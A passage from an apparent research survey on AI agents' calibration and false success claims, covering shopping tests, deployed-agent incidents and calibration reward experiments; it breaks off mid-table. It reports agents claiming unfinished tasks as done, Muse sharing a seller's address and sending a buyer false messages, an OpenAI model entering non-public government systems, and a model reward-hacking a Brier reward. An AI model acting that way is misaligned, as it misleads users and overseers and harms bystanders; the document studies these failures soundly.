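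A conflict between an agent's report and the record of its run does not prove that the model took the evidence into account when it wrote the report, because in a long run the relevant step may be far back. Doubts that the agent wrote down during the run are better evidence that it did. In one of the OSWorld runs that Kumar and colleagues recorded, the agent wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then reported it as done. But 45% of the successful runs also contained remarks about changing approach or things not working, so an earlier doubt alone doesn't show that the agent had reason to reject its final claim.

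Misreading is the hardest of the three to isolate. In an example from Rosset and colleagues, a screenshot shows a booking calendar, but the agent reports that there is no booking system. The agent may have missed the calendar, or it may have seen it and reported otherwise. An auditor could show the model the same screenshot again and ask only whether it contains a calendar. A correct answer would make misreading a less likely explanation.

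Some agents do check their work, but the check is faulty. For this reason, *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), a study of command-line agents, examines separately whether an agent tests its finished work, whether the test result is correct, and whether the agent fixes the problems it finds. In *Multi-step SWE*, Qwen 3.8 Max put the arguments of an email command in the wrong order to match a test it had written, although the official standard was in its workspace.

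Other agents conclude too much from a valid check. Yang and colleagues analyzed 339 claims from real coding sessions that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, while only 13% misdescribed what an action or check had shown. In one case, a rebuilt plugin passed a test that used a stand-in for the real program, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

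## Reports from deployed agents: product tests, developers' disclosures and incidents

An auditor of benchmark runs can compare an agent's claims with a database. When an agent acts for a real user, the evidence is usually a company's own test, a developer's statement or a few screenshots. This evidence is less useful than a benchmark for determining causes and rates, but it includes people whom benchmarks leave out, such as a buyer who drives half an hour to a meeting that the agent's user doesn't know about.

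### Visa's shopping test

In November 2026, the card company Visa published a test in which 22 models from 12 developers helped a customer choose a TV, a laptop or a personal care appliance. Each model went through 15 scenarios three times, for a total of 990 runs. Another AI agent played the customer (Roberts, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, 2026). The customer agent had a list of needs, such as a TV that works with a child's game console and a 30-day return window, but volunteered only some of them, so the model had to ask about the rest.

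To pass, a model had to uncover every need and then make the right decision, including buying nothing if no product fit. WebShop is easier to pass, because the agent gets the full request at the start and a lucky guess counts as a success.

The models failed 42.8% of the runs, which the headline of Roberts's article rounds up to "nearly 50%". In 54% of the failed runs, the model bought something anyway.

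| Result | Share of all runs |
|---|---|
| Passed | 57% |
| Failed, with a purchase | 23% |
| Failed, without a purchase | 20% |

If every passed run ended in a purchase, 29% of all purchases were unsound. The share is higher if some passed runs correctly ended without a purchase.

Visa also failed models that bought a TV before uncovering every need, even if the TV happened to fit. These models had no good basis for confidence in their choice. A model's stated certainty doesn't affect whether it passes. A model that recommends the wrong TV fails even if it adds a warning, so the pass rate reflects only one of the three signs of confidence, the decision to act.

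The five models that uncovered the most needs passed 70.2% of their runs, and the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4%. Part of the difference arises because a model can't pass without uncovering every need, so not all of it is evidence that asking leads to better choices.

All three attempts at a scenario succeeded only 34.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, the 57.2% average success rate would give about 19%, so successes cluster in certain models and scenarios. But one success is still weak evidence of reliability, because the chance that the model also passes the other two attempts is 34.2/57.2, or about 60%. A user who trusts an agent after one good choice would see it fail at least one of two repeats about 40% of the time.

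The ranking of the models is less certain than the averages. Agents from Google and Meta shared first place with 82%, a Claude agent came third with 76%, and an OpenAI agent came sixth with 64%. Each had only 45 runs, so three successful runs separate first place from third. Even if the runs were independent, a score of 82% would be consistent with a true success rate from about 69% to 91%.

These percentages don't apply directly to everyday shopping because the simulated customer was designed to withhold needs and the test stopped before checkout, which Visa plans to add later. Visa also sells services for purchases by AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in how reliable people think those agents are. In Visa's consumer survey, 72% of Americans had used an AI assistant, but only 23% trusted AI to handle payments for them.

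### Two agents with a real credit card

Around Black Friday 2026, the advertising agency Dentsu gave two consumer agents, OpenAI's Dot and Meta's Muse, access to a credit card and had them shop at Walmart, Target, Best Buy and Amazon. They spent $1,845.64 on 22 orders, according to Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access*. Both had the same assignments, including 12 purchases of toys, running gear and kitchen appliances under a price cap. Dentsu used Claude as the judge, and Dot received a B+ and Muse a B−.

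Both agents stopped comparing early. When they were free to choose the brand, Muse considered only one brand in eight of ten cases, and Dot averaged fewer than two per assignment. An agent that looks at one brand and buys is acting as if further search would not change its choice. That may be sensible for a cheap toy, where a slightly better product isn't worth much effort. But the user sees only the order and can't tell how little the agent compared. Muse also waited until Black Friday to buy and spent $14.32 more than it would have midweek.

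Dot sent more than 100 messages in a week to Daniel Knauf, the executive who described the study, and he called it "a lot of nagging". If each message took 3 dollars' worth of attention, the value assumed for a question in the earlier examples, 100 messages would take 300 dollars' worth, about a sixth of what the two agents spent together. Some were probably updates that needed no answer and took less of his attention. But so many messages may lead a user to stop reading them carefully, as programmers seem to do with permission prompts.

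The bank separately flagged four transactions as possible fraud, and Dentsu had to clear them by hand before the test could continue. These were apparently false alarms, since Dentsu had sent the agents to shop. A fraud filter can detect an unusual payment, but it can't detect whether the agent chose the right product.

Shops caused some of the problems. In two instances, the final price differed from the price on the page. One retailer blocked all 158 requests from the agents, and another let through three of nearly 150. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) therefore tests merchants instead of agents. For a specific purchase, it checks whether the merchant's published information settles each thing the buyer needs to know, such as the total price, the return terms or the exact variant. A page can be accessible to agents and easy to read but still leave one of these unsettled. An agent that is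 certain about its purchase on such a page must be overconfident, however well it reads the page.

### What vendors promise about confirmation

Asking the user to confirm a purchase is the most common safeguard vendors describe for checkout, but many describe none. In *Agentic Capability Report*, Kazlauskas (2026) scored 45 browser tools for Decodo, which sells proxy and web-scraping services and so has a commercial interest in browser automation. The scores mainly reflect what vendors write about their products. A tool got 2 points for a capability that its documentation describes clearly, 1 for a partial or implied claim, and 0 for no mention. Decodo then tested some claims by hand and lowered the totals of five tools.

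Completing a purchase had the lowest average score of the ten capabilities, 0.43 out of 2. Six tools got full marks for it, but only two of them, Amazon Nova Act and ChatGPT Desktop, also have a documented pause before irreversible actions. Of the 35 tools clearly documented as carrying out multi-step tasks, 18 have no documented pause. Seven tools without a documented pause can run while the user is away.

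A tool may pause even if its documentation doesn't mention it, so these counts measure what customers can learn in advance, not how the tools behave. The scoring has other weaknesses. Kazlauskas counts ten tools with a documented pause but names only nine. One of the nine, the coding agent Devin, lost the points awarded for pausing partly because a promotional demo showed it fixing bugs that did not exist. That is a reason to distrust the demo, but it isn't evidence of whether Devin asks before deleting a file.

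The hands-on tests are more informative, though small. Fellou had the best documentation score, 19 out of 20, but it got stuck on complex page layouts and sometimes repeated itself. Devin finished only two of ten tasks without an error.

### What developers have disclosed

Before Meta released Muse in September 2026, it knew that the agent had changed a user's password without permission in a recent test, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*. The article reports that Zuckerberg ordered the release because a rival agent was gaining users. A Meta spokesperson disputed this, saying the company had delayed Muse for several months to get it right. The Indian newspaper Mint reports that Meta describes Muse as requiring permission for sensitive actions, such as sending email or making purchases, and as keeping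 a record of what it does. One failure in a test before release can't show how well those controls work now.

An agent can also take unauthorized actions during a search task. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service while researching public statistics. By OpenAI's account, the model had trouble finding the figures and then did things it had no permission to do. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials. The model's goal was harmless, but it seems to have kept pursuing it when it should have reported that it could not find the answer. In BrowseConf, where the prompt forbade giving up, a failed search could end only in a wrong answer, but an agent with wider access can also continue by taking actions it has no permission to take.

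An agent that misjudges its situation can produce the same result as one that ignores a limit. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models had been told they were in a simulation and discounted evidence that the systems they reached were real.

Outside researchers have found false claims of completion in conditions closer to everyday use than a benchmark. *Agents of Chaos* describes a February 2026 trial in which several agents reported that a task was complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. It classifies eight of its 16 case studies as harmful. Case studies can show that false claims occur, but not how often, so they can't replace the false-success rates from audited runs.

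### Five incidents

In November 2026, a tech investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs that were not on his shopping list. He had given an AI agent a photo of the list, and the agent put four cartons of 18 eggs in his cart. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports that when Smith asked why, the agent replied that it had no good answer and could find no note about the number. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in the photo. When Smith pointed out that the list had no such line, the agent concluded that it had added the eggs "without any reason".

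The agent's explanation about the photo was wrong, and its final answer is not much better as evidence. A model asked about an earlier action answers from the record available to it, and if that record contains no reason for the action, the model can only guess. The harm was small, but a shop is unlikely to take back fresh eggs, so Smith could expect a refund at most.

A keyboard sale in Toronto two months earlier is better documented. Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer, had let Muse manage his listings on Facebook Marketplace for a day. Muse agreed on a price with a buyer named Usman and sent him Robb's address. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from screenshots. Usman reached the building at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. At 9:27, Robb's account replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale. Usman left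 at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

Muse gave Robb a more truthful account than it gave the buyer, Usman. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reports that Muse told Robb the pickup had failed and the reply had been wrong, and proposed to stop claiming he was home when it could not verify this. But it sent Usman an apology in Robb's name with an invented excuse, that he "got tied up", according to the Guardian's interviews, which Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarizes. Usman had brought his wife and daughter, and he believed throughout that he was writing to Robb. Muse offered to arrange the sale for another day, which would have repaired part of the damage but could not undo the disclosure of Robb's address.

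The other three incidents involve less detail:

- An early user of Instinct, a personal assistant from the startup Spear Street Technology, found that it had sent an email on their behalf without consent, according to SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns*. A follow-up can correct an email but not unsend it.
- A venture investor asked Instinct for a table at a New York restaurant that takes bookings through Resy. The agent contacted Resy "hundreds of times every hour of the day", in CNN's account as quoted in Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts*, and Resy banned the investor. He found out when he tried to log in. Resy later restored the account, according to Fingerprint's *How to Detect Instinct’s AI Agent*, a post by a company that sells software for detecting such agents.
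- Mohammed Sanjeed, an AI consultant in Bengaluru, asked an assistant called Faff to book a courier. Mint's *AI in your WhatsApp* reports that he ended up with bookings on three platforms, a delayed refund, and a delivery worker who begged him to stop the calls that came every minute. Services of this kind may combine AI with human staff, so it isn't certain that an AI agent made every booking.

### Misplaced confidence, loose permission and hostile messages

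Better calibration would have prevented only some of these failures. One useful way to tell which is to ask whether an agent whose confidence matched its accuracy would have done the same thing.

The agent was probably not calibrated about the eggs. Nothing in Smith's list supported four cartons, so a calibrated agent should have given them a low probability and left them out or asked.

The keyboard sale is harder to classify. Robb says that he entered his address as the pickup location but never allowed Muse to give it to buyers. Mint reports that he later realized he had chosen "Always" on a permission prompt and had assumed that Muse would still ask him about offers. Meta says that Muse did not breach its privacy controls, but promised to make the prompt clearer. Both accounts can be true if the permission was broader than Robb understood. In that case, Muse could have been right to be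 confident that it was allowed to accept the offer, and even a perfect confidence score would not have protected him.

A permission of this kind also replaces the earlier rule that an agent should ask more readily when a mistake would do more harm. Choosing "Always" approves every message before anyone knows what it will contain, whether it is a question about the keyboard's color or a request for the seller's address.

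The message "Yep I'm here!" is a different kind of error, because no permission could have made it true. Muse had no way to verify where Robb was, so a calibrated agent would not have made the claim. Still, the message may not show overconfidence, because Muse called it an auto-reply. If a fixed rule produced it, the agent may never have estimated whether Robb was home.

The agent in the Resy case had no obvious false belief. It may have judged correctly that each check had a small chance of finding a table, but it ignored what hundreds of checks an hour would do to the user's standing with the site. Faff may have made the duplicate courier bookings for a similar reason, if it tried several platforms to improve the chance of getting a courier. It may also have failed to notice that an earlier booking had gone through, which would be an error about the state of the task.

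None of the accounts mentions an attacker, but hostile messages are a separate risk. According to SC Media, testers also reported that Instinct was easy to phish, meaning that a deceptive message could trick it. Calibration offers little protection because it is an average over the cases an agent normally meets. Suppose an agent is 99% confident that the messages it acts on are genuine, and 99% of them are. An attacker who discovers which messages fool it can send only those, and the agent will be wrong about all of them while still being 99% confident.

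### What a human check catches

The egg order also shows how a user can miss an agent's mistake. The agent told Smith that it had put the cartons in "the cart you checked out". If that is accurate, the agent did not buy anything without approval, because Smith completed the order himself and missed the mistake at the confirmation step.

This fits the earlier experiment in which people reviewed a computer-use agent's work and overlooked small but important errors. Extra items may be especially easy to miss. A shopper who checks the cart against a list will notice that the milk is missing, but has no reason to look for eggs that aren't on the list. For much the same reason, Rosset and colleagues had their automated verifier check for side effects in a separate pass.

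Robb, by contrast, had nothing to review. He told the Guardian that he never received notice of the transaction or the meeting, and by the time Muse reported the problem, the buyer had gone. A message when Muse agreed to the pickup would have given him several hours to cancel, but it would not have protected his address if Muse had already sent it. To protect the address, Muse would have had to ask him before first sending it.

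Dentsu's test had the opposite problem. A user with more than 100 messages from an agent has many chances to catch a mistake but little reason to expect one in any particular message. These are only anecdotes, and two of the three users were trying out a new product. They illustrate why the share of mistakes that users catch can differ so much between products that nominally give users the same right to approve actions. That share determines how useful it is to ask for approval.

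### Who bears the loss

Roberts notes that it is still unclear who is liable when an agent makes a purchase its user did not want. Card networks now have rules that cover purchases by agents, and new protocols record what the user authorized, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove*. In Europe, Visa and more than 30 card issuers have begun to process live purchases by agents. Each payment is tied to a verified user and that user's specific instruction, as The Paypers' *Visa expands agentic commerce access in Europe* describes.

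A record like this can settle whether the user allowed an agent to pay, but it helps less when the agent had permission to buy something and chose badly. If the request for waterproof sneakers with soft soles under 90 dollars is recorded only as "sneakers, up to 90 dollars", a hard-soled pair for 80 dollars complies with the recorded instruction. The shop has delivered what the agent ordered and the card company has a valid authorization, so the user has to return the shoes or keep them. With a more detailed instruction on record, the user could prove the mistake, but that would not determine whether the user, the shop or the agent's developer should pay for it.

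Uncertainty about liability may also affect which products exist. Kazlauskas attributes the low scores for checkout to vendors' fear of buying the wrong thing with someone else's money. This is Decodo's interpretation, and technical difficulty could also explain the scores.

Some of the harm in these incidents fell on people who had never chosen to use an agent. Usman lost an evening, and the courier could not continue his work. A user who decides when the agent should ask may not count this harm. If asking costs 3 dollars and a mistake costs the user 30 dollars, the earlier rule allows the agent to act without asking when its confidence is above 90%. If the same mistake also costs a stranger 60 dollars, the total loss is 90 dollars and the threshold rises to about 97%. An agent that serves only its user's interests will therefore ask too rarely, even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated.

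### Why incidents don't give a rate

The Indian Express reports that Muse has had "only a few safety hiccups" and cites an estimate of 1.8 million daily users. This doesn't show that serious mistakes are rare. If one user in 10,000 suffered one each day, there would be 180 cases a day, and newspapers would report almost none of them.

The people in the published cases are also unusual. Robb reviews technology, Sanjeed is an AI consultant, and the other two whose occupations are known are investors. They adopted agents early, and some had an audience for their complaints. A less connected user with the same problem would probably only contact customer support.

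The mistakes that get attention are the ones users notice. A user will notice an order of seventy-two eggs, and angry buyers leave ratings. But a user may take months to notice that a TV lacks a video format they need, and one who receives a decent blender will never learn that the agent considered only one brand. Judging by the published examples, most of the errors in Visa's test were similarly hard for users to notice and would rarely lead to an incident report.

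Counting articles would instead overstate the number of incidents. The Guardian reported Robb's sale in September, and *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) covered it three weeks later, but all the articles about it concern the same evening. They also disagree on the price. The screenshot of the listing shows 15 Canadian dollars, while Mint reports 600 dollars and mentions an error in how the price was displayed.

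Incident databases reduce such double counting, but they depend on the same reports. The AI Incident Database's entry on Instinct rests on a single article. The OECD monitor's entry is titled *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026). Its AI-generated summary refers to "emails", whereas SC Media mentions only one email, sent on behalf of one user. According to Mint, the evaluation group METR had collected 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent. Calculating a rate from this count would require the number of tasks that agents carried out in the same period.

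These records also don't show how confident the agents were. No published account of the five incidents includes a probability stated by the agent before it acted, and NDTV Profit points out that Robb's screenshots don't explain why Muse made its decisions. Finding the cause of an incident would require the full record of the agent's run, including what the agent had read and which permissions applied at each step.

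The same data would have to include successful runs. Jatin Sandilya, who runs an insurance brokerage in New York, told Mint that Muse had sold his bed and mattress, dealing with the buyer without involving him. Much the same behavior caused Robb's trouble, but because Sandilya's sale went well, the press presented it as a recommendation.

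## Experiments on remedies: training, correcting and using confidence

A developer can train a model to state its confidence more accurately, correct the stated confidence after a run, or use the uncorrected numbers to choose better actions. Researchers have tried all three approaches, mostly with small open models and on tasks where mistakes have no consequences.

### Why a Brier reward favors honest confidence

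To give a model a reason to report doubt, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted each answer's Brier score from its reward for being right:

R = Y − (c − Y)²,

where Y is again the outcome (1 or 0) and c the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

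E[R] = p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = p² − (c − p)².

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when c = p. A model with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns 0.36 on average if it states 60%, but only about 0.24 if it states 95%. A model that states its true chance of being right earns p² on average, which grows with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

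A logarithmic penalty also favors honest confidence, but it has no upper limit and can make deliberately wrong answers score higher than honest attempts. With a 50% chance of being right, a model that reports its confidence honestly would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, but it could score zero by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. The wrong answer scores higher whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so honest confidence never scores below zero on average.

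Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA questions, supplying the paragraphs instead of letting it search. Compared with training for correctness alone, the Brier reward cut the calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. A second model trained to grade the first model's answers did nearly as well, with an error of 0.07. On six other sets of questions, the grader's scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the confidence of the model trained with the Brier reward, with an average AUROC of 0.58 against 0.68.

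### The tie at zero confidence

Xuan and colleagues found a weakness in this reward when they applied it to search agents. At zero confidence, a right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong one. On hard questions an agent gains little by trying, because raising the chance of success from zero to 10% adds only 0.01 to the average reward. The agent can settle for giving bad answers and stating zero confidence in them.

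One fix is to multiply the Brier penalty by a weight λ below 1. With λ = 1/3, a right answer at zero confidence earns 2/3. Xuan and colleagues also designed a margin-separated reward, which pays

- 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − c)²] for a right answer, and
- −β₂c² for a wrong one.

A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. To find the best confidence under this reward, take the average,

E[R] = p × [1 + β₁ − β₁(1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × β₂c²,

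and set its slope in c to zero:

2pβ₁(1 − c) − 2(1 − p)β₂c = 0, so c = β₁p / [β₁p + β₂(1 − p)].

For any p strictly between 0 and 1, this equals p only if β₁ = β₂. If β₂ is twice β₁, an agent with an 80% chance of being right does best to state 67%. If β₁ is twice β₂, an agent with a 50% chance does best to state 67%. Unequal weights don't change the order of the scores, but they train the agent to be over- or underconfident. The paper's definition of the reward requires only that both weights be positive.

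With equal weights β, the margin-separated reward is (1 + β) times the weighted Brier reward with λ = β/(1 + β). For example, setting β to 1/2 gives the same incentives as λ = 1/3. Any advantage of one over the other must then come from the choice of weights, the handling of badly formatted answers, or chance.

### Results for search agents

Xuan and colleagues trained three models to search their fixed copy of Wikipedia. The table gives accuracy and ECE on SimpleQA-verified, which they did not use for training.

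| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 34.8%, 0.610 | 40.7%, 0.441 | 42.2%, 0.287 |
| Plain Brier (λ = 1) | 21.2%, 0.027 | 24.4%, 0.050 | 33.1%, 0.036 |
| Weighted Brier (λ = 1/3) | 35.8%, 0.203 | 40.5%, 0.177 | 40.1%, 0.127 |
| Margin-separated | 36.6%, 0.192 | 40.9%, 0.150 | 41.8%, 0.106 |

The margin-separated reward cut the calibration error by 63% to 68% here and by 23% to 59% on the two datasets used for training. Accuracy stayed the same or rose, apart from losses of less than one point for Qwen3-4B.

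The plain Brier reward gave the lowest errors but greatly reduced accuracy. The 3B model seems to have exploited the tie, because its results on all three datasets match those of an agent that states only 100% or 0% confidence and is always wrong when it states 0%. On Natural Questions, such an agent would state 0% for about 69% of the questions, although the 3B model answered 43% correctly when trained for correctness alone. The Brier-trained model's AUROC of 0.941 on this dataset is misleading, because an agent can easily recognize a wrong answer that it gave on purpose.

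The margin-separated reward did not cause this collapse, but the models trained with it may still not have learned finely graded probabilities. For the two smaller models, the Brier score and the ECE differ by at most 0.003 on every dataset. The simplest explanation is that nearly all their confidence scores were close to 0% or 100%. Such scores can help a user decide which answers to check, but they are too coarse for a threshold such as the 99.6% needed for a 500-dollar flight.

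Xuan and colleagues report that when the models used a live search service instead of the Wikipedia copy, they were still better calibrated than models given ordinary training, and their accuracy was within one percentage point. The effect on ranking varied by model. AUROC was higher than after ordinary training for the 3B model (0.823 compared with 0.659) but lower for Qwen3-4B (0.765 compared with 0.825).

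The method also worked less well on hard mathematics. With a code interpreter, the 3B model's ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on problems from the 2024 AIME competition.

### A second test with a different winner

*DualStake* proposes a rival reward and compares it with the others on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives averages over eight sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
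|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 37.0% | 0.518 | 0.552 |
| Correctness only, then temperature scaling | 37.0% | 0.151 | 0.538 |
| Plain Brier | 36.7% | 0.188 | 0.682 |
| Margin-separated | 33.5% | 0.300 | 0.684 |
| DualStake | 37.5% | 0.178 | 0.712 |

(The paper prints an average AUROC of 0.647 for the margin-separated reward, but its eight results average 0.684.)

Here the agent trained with the plain Brier reward kept its accuracy, while the one trained with the margin-separated reward lost some. On TriviaQA, the margin-separated agent was right 63.5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.424. At that accuracy, overconfidence can account for at most 0.365 of the ECE, since confidence can't exceed 100%, so the agent must often have been underconfident. Setting β₂ above β₁ would cause underconfidence, but other differences in training could too.

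Temperature scaling had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), but its average Brier score was 0.249, almost the same as the 0.25 an agent would get by stating 50% confidence for every question. Its errors on most of the individual datasets were also consistent with a constant score of about 50%. Temperature scaling removed most of the overconfidence by making the scores nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

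In theory, DualStake's own reward encourages an agent to state extreme confidence. It gives +c for a right answer and −c for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence, limited to the range from 0.1 to 0.9. If the agent's chance of being right is p, its average reward is (2p − 1)c. The best policy is therefore to state at least 90% when the answer is more likely right than wrong, and at most 10% otherwise. For example, an agent with a 60% chance of being right would do best to state at least 90%. The reward still produced the best average Brier score, perhaps because training stopped well short of that policy.

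DualStake also applies its reward to two confidence scores, one stated after the last search and one after the answer. Before calibration training, the earlier score had the lower ECE in all four models tested, although the agent had the same evidence both times. This fits the suggestion that committing to an answer raises confidence. It would also be a reason to ask an action agent for its score before it chooses what to buy.

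### Training each step on the final outcome

An action agent needs useful confidence before the end of a run. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara of the software company SAP trained agents to write, along with every action, the probability that the whole run would succeed. When the run ends, its outcome becomes the label for every step, and each step earns

r = 1 − (c − Y)².

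By the same calculation as before, this reward is highest on average when c equals the chance of eventual success given everything that has happened so far.

Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on recorded runs, where the agent never acts on its own choices. The table compares the model's confidence before and after training with two simpler signals. The first, token entropy, measures how spread out the model's token probabilities are, and was calculated from the untrained model. The second, in the last column, uses only the step number and output length, fitted to known outcomes.

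| AUROC on recorded runs | Confidence, untrained | Confidence, trained | Token entropy, untrained | Step number and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.741 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.667 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.806 | 0.799 |

(TextWorld, like ALFWorld, is a text game.)

The rise on WebShop is the largest, but it is based on only 18 to 23 steps from successful runs. The 95% interval for the trained agent is 0.773 to 0.910, which is too narrow because steps from the same run share an outcome. Part of the gain also comes from the agent learning to write a score at all. In a related WebShop test, the untrained agent gave a usable score in only 8% of samples, and Hathidara counted each missing score as 50%.

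Simpler signals sometimes outperformed the trained confidence. Step number and length did so in both text games, and the untrained model's token entropy did so on ALFWorld. But training added information that step number and length don't explain. After a correction for both, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.811 on WebShop and 0.63 to 0.68 in the games, while the untrained confidence was close to chance.

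The formula for the confidence reward again mattered little. Six versions reached AUROCs from 0.820 to 0.882 on WebShop, with overlapping intervals, although in theory some of the formulas don't favor honest confidence. Training without any reward for confidence reached 0.559.

Hathidara then trained the agent while it played ALFWorld, with six attempts at each task. Four versions of the reward cut the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The agent completed 19% to 20% of its runs, about the same share as before, even though the combined reward has the same tie at zero confidence that hurt the search agents.

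Most of the drop in ECE could come from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Failed runs last longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that stated 5.7% at every step would have an ECE of zero but give no useful warning.

The ranking of early steps also improved, though less. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, while ranking by step number alone was no better than chance. Of the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% led to success, up from 49%.

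These gains came mainly from recognizing hard tasks. When Hathidara compared good and bad attempts at the same task, no version of the training produced a significant improvement on ALFWorld. TextWorld showed some early improvement, but a control experiment did not establish that the confidence reward caused it. A user could use such a signal to decide whether to delegate a task, but it would be less helpful for telling whether a particular attempt at a booking has gone wrong.

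Training on live WebShop runs was inconclusive. The agent succeeded in 0.9% of runs before training and 1.6% after, and only two or three test tasks had both a successful and a failed attempt to compare.

### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

Another approach leaves the agent unchanged and trains a small model to judge its finished runs. Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in their paper on agentic confidence calibration, computes 48 features from the run's token probabilities:

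- 19 describe change from step to step, such as the largest fall in average token probability.
- 14 describe the first and last steps.
- 10 describe how steady the probabilities are within steps.
- 5 describe length, including the number of steps and the average number of tokens in each.

HTC multiplies each feature by a fitted weight, adds the results and converts the sum z into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). One version also drops features that contribute little, usually leaving 5 to 23.

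HTC has so few parameters that it needs little data. Zhang and colleagues used 165 to 500 labeled runs per benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled the runs by comparing each answer with a reference, and it agreed with human experts in 90% to 95% of the cases checked. With 100 to 400 runs from one of the benchmarks, HTC's errors were smaller and varied less than those of neural networks. Once the features have been computed, HTC scores a run in less than a millisecond.

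The table compares HTC with the average token probability of the run's last step. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), like GPQA, contains very difficult questions. GAIA is the closest to web use, since its tasks require several tools and involve real websites and documents.

| Benchmark | ECE, last step | ECE, HTC | AUROC, last step | AUROC, HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.101 | 0.068 | 0.699 | 0.752 |
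| GPQA | 0.424 | 0.102 | 0.614 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.686 | 0.031 | 0.604 | 0.644 |
| GAIA | 0.382 | 0.142 | 0.607 | 0.686 |

In one GAIA task, the agent had to find the maximum length of an animal in a National Geographic video. It answered 1.3 meters, but the correct answer was 1.8. The last step's token probability implied 93% confidence, while HTC gave the run a confidence of 28%.

The published scores imply that the agent solved only about 10% of the HLE questions. Forecasting 10% for every question would give a Brier score of about 0.09, the same as HTC's. A similar estimate suggests that HTC did beat a constant forecast on SimpleQA and GPQA.

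Length is again a strong signal. On 3,446 runs pooled from seven benchmarks, the five length features alone had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.843 for all 48 features. Pooling probably raised both figures, because a model can score well by detecting which benchmark a run came from. On single benchmarks, HTC's AUROC never exceeded 0.82.

A calibrator can work on new tasks if they resemble the ones it was trained on. After training on SimpleQA, HTC had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, slightly lower than after training on HotpotQA itself, but its ECE on GPQA was 0.304. A version trained on seven benchmarks had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, which was not one of them. Its AUROC was 0.647, below the 0.686 from training on GAIA directly. Labeled shopping runs would be the safest training data for a shopping agent's calibrator, but nobody has tried HTC on purchases.

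### WebUncertainty: using doubt to plan and search

The remedies so far are meant to make confidence more accurate. *WebUncertainty* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an agent's stated uncertainty to choose how it plans and acts.

Before each planning step, the model rates its uncertainty about the task from 0 to 1. If the rating is 0.4 or below, it writes a full plan and starts on the first part; otherwise, it chooses only the next goal. Both methods can fail, as the paper shows with a book search on Amazon. The full plan relies on a "Publication Year" filter that the page doesn't have, while planning one goal at a time leads the agent to pick the highest-rated book on the current page without sorting all the results.

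To carry out each goal, the agent searches among possible actions with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores a branching set of choices and spends more effort on promising ones. The model proposes K actions with confidence scores c₁ to c_K, whose average is E. The method then computes

- epistemic uncertainty, 1 − E, meant to capture missing knowledge, and
- aleatoric uncertainty, H × E, meant to capture a choice between several good options.

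H is the entropy of the scores after they are scaled to add up to 1. It runs from 0, when one action has all the confidence, to 1, when all the actions have equal confidence.

These measures apply when another model rates the page an action leads to as unpromising. If both uncertainties are high, the branch gets a penalty of −5. If only epistemic uncertainty is high, the penalty is −1 and the search backs up. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, the branch keeps its rating and the agent tries the other actions. If both are low, the branch gets zero and the agent proposes new actions.

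The formulas don't always measure what their labels describe. If an agent gives three buttons 90% confidence each, its epistemic uncertainty is 0.10. If it gives the right button 90% and two wrong ones 10% each, its epistemic uncertainty rises to 0.63, even though its confidence scores now single out the right button. This happens because the average E falls whenever the agent correctly rejects bad options.

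The table gives success rates on WebArena's 812 tasks and on 129 WebVoyager tasks, which use real websites. WebPilot also uses tree search, and AgentOccam is a strong agent with a simpler design.

| Agent | WebArena, GPT-4-Turbo | WebArena, Qwen-Max | WebVoyager, GPT-4-Turbo | WebVoyager, Qwen-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebPilot | 37.6% | 34.5% | 62.0% | 55.8% |
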